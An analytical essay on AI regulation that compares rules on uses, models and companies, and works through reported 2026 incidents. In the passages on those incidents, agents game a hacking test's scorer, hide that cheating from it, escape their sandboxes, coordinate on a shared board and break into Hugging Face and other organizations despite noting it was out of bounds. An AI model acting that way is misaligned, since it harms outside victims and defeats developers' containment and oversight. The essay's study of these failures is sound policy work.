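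Howard's description of a model as a function is accurate for weights stored on a disk, which are inert. But a developer cannot train or test an agent without letting it act. OpenAI runs its agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions an agent chooses. The safety of people outside the company during training therefore depends partly on how well the sandbox works.

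AI agents also weaken the link between a user's purpose and any resulting harm. When a hammer injures someone, the person holding it was careless or meant to hurt them, but an agent can be given a legitimate task and choose a harmful way to do it. A law that sorts uses into acceptable and unacceptable ones would be hard to apply to such a case, because the use would look acceptable.

The pathogen comparison can also mislead, because an escaped virus needs no further help from the laboratory, while an agent needs a great deal of computing power, which its developer can usually cut off. When OpenAI realized in July that its agents were attacking its own network, it began shutting down the tests running them.

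### The July attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in work that a law limited to applications would not have covered. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these experiments, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but agents found ways to get both. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. They had the affected internal service rebuilt, and the company then resumed testing how well its models could break into software.

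On 8 July, agents in those tests set up a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep all these agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July.

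Several parties suffered damage:

- **Hugging Face** lost control of part of its systems. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.
- **A customer of Modal**, a company that rents out computing power, had an application on Modal's platform that an agent broke into and used as a base for later attacks.
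- **OpenAI** was a victim of its own agents. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company says that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction of the attack on 27 July that also dealt with customer content.

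Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alarms led it to its agents' activity on 19 July, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. A smaller company with weaker defences might not have noticed, and OpenAI might then have found out later or never.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. They had been told to exploit flaws in pieces of software, but some of the flaws were impossible to exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents soon worked out the answers illegitimately. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how they had got the answers, so the whole operation did nothing for their scores. But the agents expected a check, so they kept looking for ways to fool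 the program. METR concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

Many agents wrote in their working notes that Hugging Face lay outside their task, but joined the attack anyway. Others refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent objected in its notes that attacking a real company was unauthorized, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they spent much effort disguising their cheating from the scorer.

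The independent investigation was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to rely heavily on AI for the analysis. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist told reporters this AI accepted the attacking agents' reasoning too readily. The findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages, which come from good records.

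### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model it used only internally had broken into three real organizations during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company had set up the tests wrongly and that the incidents went back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The breaches were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but again the victims had no part in the tests. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that Meta later made a similar admission about its own systems.

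On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped that training run. Sending questions to a chatbot is trivial compared with breaking into a company, so this case is weak evidence that training harms outsiders. It is better evidence that containment can fail, because it happened almost a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation for its research systems.

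There have probably been other cases. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told reporters that companies still decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to The Indian Express. He wants Congress to make reporting compulsory.

### Failures of engineering and oversight

LeCun told *Fortune* in an interview published on 1 October that the incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed poor design and poor human oversight, and said that many AI laboratories do not understand computer security. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had likewise held OpenAI's management responsible, as Forlini reported. Ng compared AI to aviation when he spoke in New Delhi three weeks later. He said that engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, even though nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly. NDTV Profit (2026) also reported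 his warning that companies have a reason to plead "my rogue AI did it".

OpenAI's findings mostly support this diagnosis. It had run the tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later repeated the test under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also estimated that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In both cases OpenAI was evaluating its own remedies, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards work.

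LeCun went further and said that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". That is true only in the loose sense that OpenAI had asked them to pass a hacking test. Their instructions were to attack particular pieces of software, and many of the agents noted that Hugging Face was not among these.

Some researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger security controls, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI is now working on the enclosures and also training the models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

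If LeCun is right, though, and the incidents were entirely preventable, a rule on testing would be easier to defend, because companies could comply with it. Governments regulate dams, lifts and chemical plants because their failures are engineering failures. Ng's comparison with aviation supports the same conclusion. Regulators approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, and in the United States a manufacturer needs a certificate even to fly a prototype. Engineers made flying safe by repeatedly fixing faults, but they did so under rules on development.

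Ng and LeCun could answer that liability is enough, because if the law makes OpenAI pay for the damage, it will build better sandboxes without an official telling it how. This is their best reply, and it fits Ng's demand that the law hold people responsible. Howard allows for it too, since he accepts that negligent toolmakers can be liable.

It is unclear how far current law provides for this. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the law on AI-enabled hacking is unsettled, because the offence requires someone to break in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that copied itself across the internet and disrupted thousands of computers. He had not meant to do damage, but he had released the program on purpose, and an American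 court convicted him. OpenAI's case differs because nobody there sent the agents to Hugging Face. Etzioni's guideline that an AI system is subject to the laws that apply to its human operator does not resolve this uncertainty, because a human operator is guilty only if he knew what he was doing.

A civil claim for negligence does not need proof of intent, so Hugging Face might well win one. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. A well-known company can bargain like that. Liability works less well for victims who never learn who attacked them, and it cannot fully compensate for harm greater than the developer can pay for.

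### Extinction and injury to outsiders

People arguing about the July attack often confuse the question of whether it shows that AI might wipe out humanity with the question of whether it shows that developing AI can injure people outside the laboratory. The evidence on these two questions is very different.

The attack provides little direct evidence about extinction risk. The agents were trying to pass a test. They interfered with one another, gained no access to weapons, and depended on computers that OpenAI could turn off. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reasonably treats the attack as a failure of safeguards in a research setting, not as a sign that agents were about to take over.

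The July attack weakens one reason for Ng's low estimate. He told the Senate that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but many agents in the attack wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds and continued anyway. The evidence is mixed on his guess that other AI systems would catch a rogue one. Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI, but hundreds of agents on the message board joined in.

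People who fear extinction see the attack as a warning about future systems. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot", and said that today's models could already cause incidents in which people lose control of AI. The attack makes the concern about future systems more credible because it shows that a large group of agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes, but it cannot show how much worse a later failure would be.

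AI models have already harmed outsiders during testing. While OpenAI was testing its agents in July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private data. Anthropic's models also broke into three organizations during testing. In Ng's terms, the main model in the July attack was still a technology rather than an application, because no customer could use it. Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful is therefore false if development includes testing, as it does in ordinary speech and in the AI Act.

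Howard could defend his claim by counting every test as a use, since he says that a model comes into use when somebody makes it part of a system. OpenAI had connected its model to tools and given it tasks, so on this reading the harm did arise in use. But a law on uses would then cover training runs and safety tests inside laboratories, and would no longer leave development unregulated. The premise is false if "use" means use by customers. It is close to true if "use" means any running of a model that can act, but then it cannot support the conclusion that Howard and Ng want.

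His proposal to protect sensitive infrastructure would not have helped either. It would require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to such infrastructure, but OpenAI never made that connection. It put its agents in a sandbox, and they reached Hugging Face without permission.

The premise still holds for most of the harms Ng and Perault discuss. A biased hiring tool hurts nobody until an employer screens applicants with it, and a model that can write fraudulent emails does no damage until someone sends them. The premise also holds for much research. A student who trains a small model with no internet access cannot injure a stranger by doing so, and neither can a mathematician who proves a theorem about learning. The 2026 incidents all involved capable agents that could run code and found a way to reach other people's computers. Those incidents are a reason to regulate how companies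 contain such agents during training and testing, but they give hardly any reason to regulate research like the student's or the mathematician's.

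## Rules on uses, on models and on companies

A legislature that wants to regulate how companies contain AI agents has to specify which companies its rules cover. It can write rules for particular uses of AI, for models with certain properties, or for companies that build such models. Each kind of rule misses some harms and burdens some businesses that cause no harm, so people who agree about the dangers can still prefer different rules.

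Suppose a laboratory sells access to a general-purpose model. A bank adapts the model to assess loan applications, and the adapted system wrongly rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A criminal opens an account with the laboratory and uses the same model to write messages that appear to come from the bank.

| The rule attaches to | What triggers it | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A use | The model helps decide who gets a loan | The bank |
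| A model | The laboratory used more than a set amount of computation to train it | The laboratory, for that model |
| A company | The laboratory spends more than a set sum each year on building such models | The laboratory, for all its relevant work |

The last column omits the criminal because he is already breaking the law against fraud and would ignore another rule. The three kinds of rule affect him only if they change what the laboratory lets him do.

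### Judging risk by the field of use

A use-based rule could require a bank that uses an AI model to assess loan applications to check the system for discrimination, explain refusals, or have an employee review them. The bank is well placed to do this because it knows who applied, how its staff worded the instructions to the model, and which borrowers later repaid. The laboratory that built the model doesn't have this information.

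Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators have to judge risk by field of use, because no test can guarantee how a model will behave after release. They contrast model tests with car crash tests. Engineers know which physical factors matter in a crash, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

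To show how fragile such results are, they gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests from an established safety test. They wrote each request in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capitalization and punctuation, and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% across the versions, and one model's varied by as much as 20%.

One proposal would regulate AI uses in two tiers. In high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, a person would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real decisions instead of its test scores. Lower-risk uses, such as summarizing documents, would need only warnings and disclaimers. Lending would presumably count as high-risk.

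According to Wang and colleagues, the bank would have had an easier time with an older kind of credit model, trained only on past loans. Its developers could hold back some of those loans, have the model predict who repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. That test has a clear target, covers the situations in which the bank will use the model, and gives the same result when others repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so developers measure broad abilities such as reasoning. A high reasoning score is weak evidence of how fairly the model will treat loan applicants once a bank has adapted it.

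These are good reasons to regulate the bank, but tests of the model can still be useful. The experiment used fairly small models, and even an unreliable test can reveal a dangerous skill. Auditing real decisions also works best when mistakes are small and reversible. A bank can find the applicants it wrongly refused and offer them loans, but an audit that finds a dangerous ability only after someone has used it comes too late to prevent the harm.

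### Hammond's objection

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) that use-based law often covers far more businesses than rules on the technology itself, even though it sounds friendly to business. His example is the EU's AI Act. A rule aimed at frontier laboratories would cover roughly five companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A rule on AI in lending covers every bank that uses AI, and similar rules for hiring, insurance and education cover much of the economy.

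A Texas bill shows how broad rules on uses can be. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes HB 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025. Developers, distributors and all business users except small ones would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. The bill also covered small choices leading up to a final decision, so a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Our bank might have needed them for the loan system and again for a program that drafts its loan terms.

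Hammond's own proposal is narrow. He wants the American government to monitor what frontier models can do, and to require safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. He argues that this requirement would not keep competitors out, because a company that can pay for such a run can easily afford the paperwork. He also expects that only large companies will be able to afford to build the most dangerous models at first.

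Hammond says that people who doubt that superintelligence is near can still value the information gained from watching the laboratories, because it would let the government act sooner if they turned out to be wrong. He supports this monitoring even though he thinks a comprehensive AI statute would be unwise while the technology is changing so fast and wants to deregulate most other sectors so that they can adapt.

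Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, replied within days in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Ball, 2024). He accused Hammond of overlooking a third option besides rules on models and rules on uses, which is to regulate conduct, whatever tools people use. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether the criminal writes his messages himself or has a model write them. Ball's example of a bad use-based rule was the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medicine and safety. The ban may make it illegal for an AI system to guess a pupil's mood from her face, which a teacher can lawfully do.

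Ball counted LeCun among the supporters of conduct-based law. That fits LeCun's wish to rely on existing regulatory frameworks, but not the special limits he wanted on face recognition in public places. Hammond answered in the comments that he too preferred rules on conduct to rules on uses, but that this preference had no bearing on whether the government should watch a few laboratories. He was right, because a fraud statute lets prosecutors punish a criminal but doesn't help the government find out what next year's model will be able to do.

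The objection about scope is weaker against a carefully drafted law. A rule limited to final decisions on loans would cover only lenders, which regulators already supervise. The number of companies a rule covers is also a poor measure of its burden. If five laboratories had to wait a year for permission to release each model, every business that uses their models would have to wait too. Hammond's narrow rule would not help the rejected loan applicants, so it can't replace the rules on uses that he criticizes.

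### Compute thresholds

A model-based rule needs a property that separates the models it covers from the rest. Most lawmakers have chosen training computation, measured in basic arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Developers estimate it as roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

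That model would be above the AI Act's threshold but below the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, and gives its maker extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

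*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this measure appealed to lawmakers. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict missing text. The model's errors fall fairly predictably as this stage grows, so the size of a training run gave officials a rough forecast of what the model could do. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track. Only rich companies could afford such runs, so small companies and ordinary users would escape the regulatory burden.

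Wang and colleagues add that a threshold is easy to verify and lets regulators step in before anyone is hurt. Hammond likes that a threshold is simple, but he calls it an imperfect proxy and recommends it only as a temporary measure.

The case for the threshold weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The longer o1 works on a question, the better it tends to do. A threshold for training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, so two models with the same training total can differ greatly in ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

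Developers had also begun to do more training after pretraining. When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99% of a model's training computation. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that the later stages used 10% to 20%, and expected that share to grow. Caputo was writing early that year, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Researchers disputed whether pretraining had reached a limit, but the problem for the threshold arises either way, because companies have found other ways to improve their models.

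Lawmakers could count all training computation instead, and the AI Act's wording, which refers to the cumulative amount, may allow that. But Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that such a count would raise:

- Does it include the computation that one model uses to write training text for another?
- If a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, do they count the repeated work twice?
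- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does its training ever end?
- If a covered model discovers a cheaper way to train, does the rule cover the cheaper model that results?

Regulators could answer all of these questions, but states might give different answers, and companies would try to stay just under the limit. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in European law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted one laboratory technique for altering DNA, so some seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals. These cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be no safer.

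A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will be able to train models above 10^26 operations, and officials will spend their time on models that are no longer at the frontier. Officials could keep raising the threshold, but they would then have to judge which increases were safe, a judgement the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

In our example, a model-based rule could require the laboratory to test whether its model helps with fraud and to train it to refuse. That would make the criminal's work harder, but he could switch to a smaller model, below the threshold, that still writes convincing messages. The rule would protect the loan applicants even less, because the laboratory cannot test a loan system that the bank has not built yet.

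A compute threshold is better suited to abilities that appear first in the largest models, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Even then, Wang and colleagues would use one only if rules on uses are impractical, the technology itself poses a severe and plausible risk, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

### The proposal to regulate the company

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that the law should single out large developers instead of large models. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, aimed at making them able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as people or better. The $1 billion figure is illustrative,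 and lawmakers could change it, count only spending on computation, or cover any company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI laboratory is more like a bank than a drug maker, because much of the danger depends on how the laboratory trains, tests, guards and monitors its models. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

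Some of these dangers do not come from any one model's properties. A laboratory might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government could use, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are each harmless alone, such as a capable agent with little knowledge of biology and a weaker model with dangerous biological data. The July attack on Hugging Face is a fairly good example, because it depended on how OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents as well as on what they could do.

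Regulating the company also avoids some problems of definition. Under a model-based rule, officials must decide when a developer has changed a model so much that it counts as new. Under an entity-based rule, the developer could regularly report any major new abilities it has found, whatever it calls the systems that have them. Spending is also a better trigger than dangerous behaviour because, if a model came under regulation only once its developer found that it was deceptive, the developer would have a reason not to check.

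The trigger would determine which companies the law covers, but lawmakers would still have to decide what those companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, with others, such as a chief risk officer, in between. They do not recommend a particular set and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

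Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few companies at the frontier, they would be easy to spot. The second, more serious objection is that cheaper models from smaller developers may eventually be dangerous too, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but would keep watching the leading companies while society strengthens its defences. A fixed spending threshold would also cover more companies as spending on AI grows, though it should need revision less often than a compute threshold.

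Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would not cover the bank in our example, because the bank adapts a model for one task and doesn't spend $1 billion on building general models. They leave such cases to other laws. They note that identity fraud is already illegal, and they accept that impact assessments may be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Their proposal adds to rules on uses and on conduct without replacing them.

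It also treats research differently than Etzioni's scheme does. A university laboratory would be exempt because it spends too little, so officials would not have to decide whether its work was basic or applied. But a covered company's duties could extend to its basic research. People who want to regulate applications but not basic research might accept the exemption for universities and still object to those duties.

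### When a weak rule on adapters backfires

The case so far against regulating only uses has been that such rules miss some dangers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that these rules can also make products less safe. It uses a mathematical model of two companies that each try to earn as much as possible. One company, like our laboratory, builds a general-purpose AI model, and the other, like our bank, adapts it for a particular field.

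The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the laboratory, the bank or both.
2. The laboratory and the bank bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product.
3. The laboratory chooses how safe and how capable to make its model, or withdraws.
4. The bank chooses how much safety and performance to add, or withdraws.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

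The basic result can be derived by modeling safety alone. Let β₀ be the safety of the laboratory's model and β₁ the safety of the finished loan system. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the laboratory gets a share δ of it. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and the constants c₀ and c₁ set how steeply.

- Laboratory's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Bank's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

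The solution starts with the bank, which moves last. Without regulation, the bank adds safety up to (1 − δ)r/2c₁, beyond which another unit would cost more than the bank's share of the extra revenue. The laboratory expects this and chooses a safety level of β₀ = δr/2c₀. Final safety is the sum of the two amounts.

Now suppose the regulator sets a minimum of θ for the bank alone. The bank must deliver at least θ however little the laboratory has done, so the laboratory can cut its own work and let the bank make up the difference, as long as the bank does not lose money and withdraw. The least the laboratory can do without making the bank withdraw is θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁), or nothing if that number is negative.

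The rule backfires when θ is below the unregulated level of safety and the laboratory earns more by doing this minimum than by following its usual plan. If the minimum is zero, the condition is simple:

β₁* − δr/4c₀ < θ < β₁*

Here β₁* is the final level of safety without regulation. A standard below this range is too weak to change anyone's plans, and a standard at or above β₁* cannot backfire because the bank has to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue, some standard backfires, unless one company takes all the revenue.

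If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies divide the revenue equally, each company adds 0.25 without regulation, and final safety is 0.5. If the regulator then requires 0.4 from the bank, the laboratory can earn 0.1875 by following its usual plan or 0.2, half of 0.4, by doing nothing about safety, so it does nothing. The bank has to supply all 0.4, and the finished loan system is less safe than before the rule. The table uses the same formulas to compare this outcome with those under other standards.

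| Minimum standard | Laboratory's safety | Final safety | Laboratory's profit | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Bank alone, 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Bank alone, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Laboratory alone, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Laboratory 0.5, bank 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A stricter standard for the bank alone raises final safety, but the bank bears the cost. Of all the rows, the laboratory earns most in the one where only the bank must meet a standard of 0.6, which gives laboratories a commercial reason to favour strict rules on their customers.

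Both companies do better under the joint standard in the last row than with no regulation. They could not get the same result by promising each other to invest more, because the bank moves last and would gain by adding less than it promised. The joint standard removes that incentive. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

In the full version, the companies choose performance as well as safety, and customers pay for both. Safety and performance can also interfere, making it more expensive to provide both than to provide each separately. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of this game by computer. Backfiring appeared when the standard applied mainly to the adapter and was slightly below the unregulated level of safety. In their examples with a rule on the adapter alone, the builder put its money into performance and left safety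 to the adapter.

How much this matters for real laws depends on the assumptions. One is that customers pay for safety, which is why the unregulated companies provide any. But a discriminatory loan system hurts rejected applicants, who pay the bank nothing. If fairness earns no revenue, an unregulated bank may provide hardly any, and even a weak standard would be an improvement.

The laboratory and the bank also bargain only over money. If the bank could write a minimum safety level into the contract and check that the laboratory had met it, the laboratory could not cut its safety work. The bank has no other laboratory to buy from. If it did, it might buy a safer model.

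The result also depends on how the companies divide revenue. The numerical case keeps the split equal after the rule arrives, but in the game the companies bargain over it once they know the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes their total profit, a standard of 0.4 no longer backfires. They reduce the laboratory's share to just under 40%, at which point the laboratory prefers its usual plan, and final safety stays at 0.5. Only standards between about 0.44 and 0.5 then backfire. In Laufer and colleagues' example with this kind of bargaining, a standard of 0.49 lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

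The result is therefore a warning about laws that regulate only adapters and require slightly less safety than the market already provides. It is not evidence that use-based rules usually reduce safety, and Laufer and colleagues do not test it on any actual law. It does suggest that lawmakers who regulate only uses should check how laboratories respond.

That response could affect people other than the bank's customers. When the standard for the bank is 0.6, the loan system becomes safer, but the laboratory's contribution drops from 0.25 to about 0.05. The bank's improvements protect only its loan system. If the laboratory sells the same model to everyone and has no other reason to make it safe, the criminal gets a model with fewer safeguards than it would have had without the rule.

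## The costs and limits of controlling research

If rules that apply only to banks can lead a laboratory to neglect safety, lawmakers have a reason to put duties on the laboratory too. Opponents say that such duties would protect the largest companies from competitors, end the free publication of models, violate free speech and be impossible to enforce. Biologists have worked under limits on research since the 1970s, and their experience gives some idea of the drawbacks of such limits.

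### Competition and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, LeCun warned in an October 2023 *Financial Times* interview that regulating AI research and development could lead to regulatory capture in the name of safety. He blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" at companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely.

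In New Delhi in October 2026, Ng accused businesses of talking up AI's dangers because fear brings publicity and convinces investors that the technology must be powerful, NDTV Profit reported. He also thinks they want governments to block free models, which threaten any company that has spent billions of dollars training its own.

Ng may be right about these motives, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. The effects of regulation matter more, and rules could protect large companies even if everyone who asked for them was sincere. A safety report costs about the same to prepare for a company of any size. If it costs $2 million, it takes 0.2% of a laboratory's budget of $1 billion a year, but 20% of a budget of $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz points out that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff. Perault adds that rules on building models do not by themselves protect consumers.

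The Harvard economist Jason Furman has similar worries about licensing. In *Regulating AI*, he compares it with medieval guilds and with American laws that require hospitals to get state permission before expanding. He thinks a central licensing body could easily become a gatekeeper that large companies control, and he is suspicious when technology giants campaign for regulation.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from European privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR took effect in 2018. The sites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated.

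The GDPR covers nearly every organization that handles personal data, whereas a law on frontier models can exempt small companies. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, doubt that a threshold based on training costs can do this. Several companies may contribute to one model, and it is unclear whose costs should count. They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. If regulators counted those costs, a $100 million threshold could cover start-ups. They prefer a revenue threshold, because a company with enough customers can pay for lawyers.

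Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork that regulation requires, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A company can raise a billion dollars, as LeCun's AMI Labs did, and train a very capable model before it has any customers. One figure that Appenzeller and Perault suggest as a guide is $550 billion, from a US competition bill. If that were the threshold for annual revenue, it would exempt OpenAI, Anthropic and almost every other developer.

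Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover a rich start-up with no revenue. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* objects that thresholds can put the same burdens on fast-growing start-ups as on the world's largest technology companies. That burden is real, but a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a $2 million report. Lawmakers can also combine revenue and spending thresholds. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, did so in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026. Its full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

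Some people also have a financial interest in faster AI development. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and technology lobbies that gain from short-term profits, while everyone bears the risks. He compares these groups with fossil fuel companies. A real slowdown would cost the largest AI companies a lot of money because they have spent the most on building better models.

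Government restrictions can force a leading company to withdraw its models, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The company released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more restricted version. Anthropic had no way to do that immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Brown (2026) reports in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

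The order also hurt Legion, a small San Jose start-up that sued the government because its software for lawyers depends on Anthropic's models. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with nationality checks, but Legion's Canadian developers were still cut off (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). A rule that exempts start-ups can therefore still hurt those that build on frontier models.

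Suspicion of regulatory capture is most reasonable when a company asks for paperwork that would burden its rivals but never stop its own work. It is less convincing against Amodei's proposal, because he wants to make companies wait before using a much stronger model for AI research, and that would delay Anthropic too. Open-weight models are a harder case, because anyone who publishes weights cannot meet some requirements that a company like Anthropic can easily meet.

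### Openness

The government's order worked because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using them. Defenders of open models therefore worry about laws that place duties on developers, even when those laws do not mention open weights.

| Duty on the developer | Can it comply after publishing the weights? |
|---|---|
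| Test the model before release | Yes |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Cut off users who abuse the model | No |
| Withdraw the model in an emergency | No |

A law that imposed either of the last two duties on every covered model would in effect ban open weights for those models. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency shutdown power, so its supporters need to explain how that power would apply to published weights.

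Losing open models would have drawbacks. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that they encourage competition and let a wider variety of people develop AI. Academics can retrain an open model and examine its workings without asking its maker. Small companies can build on a large company's work, as Nous Research does with Meta's Llama models. If a law counted Meta's training costs against Nous, a small company would take on duties meant for a large one. Lawmakers can avoid this by counting only the work each company does itself.

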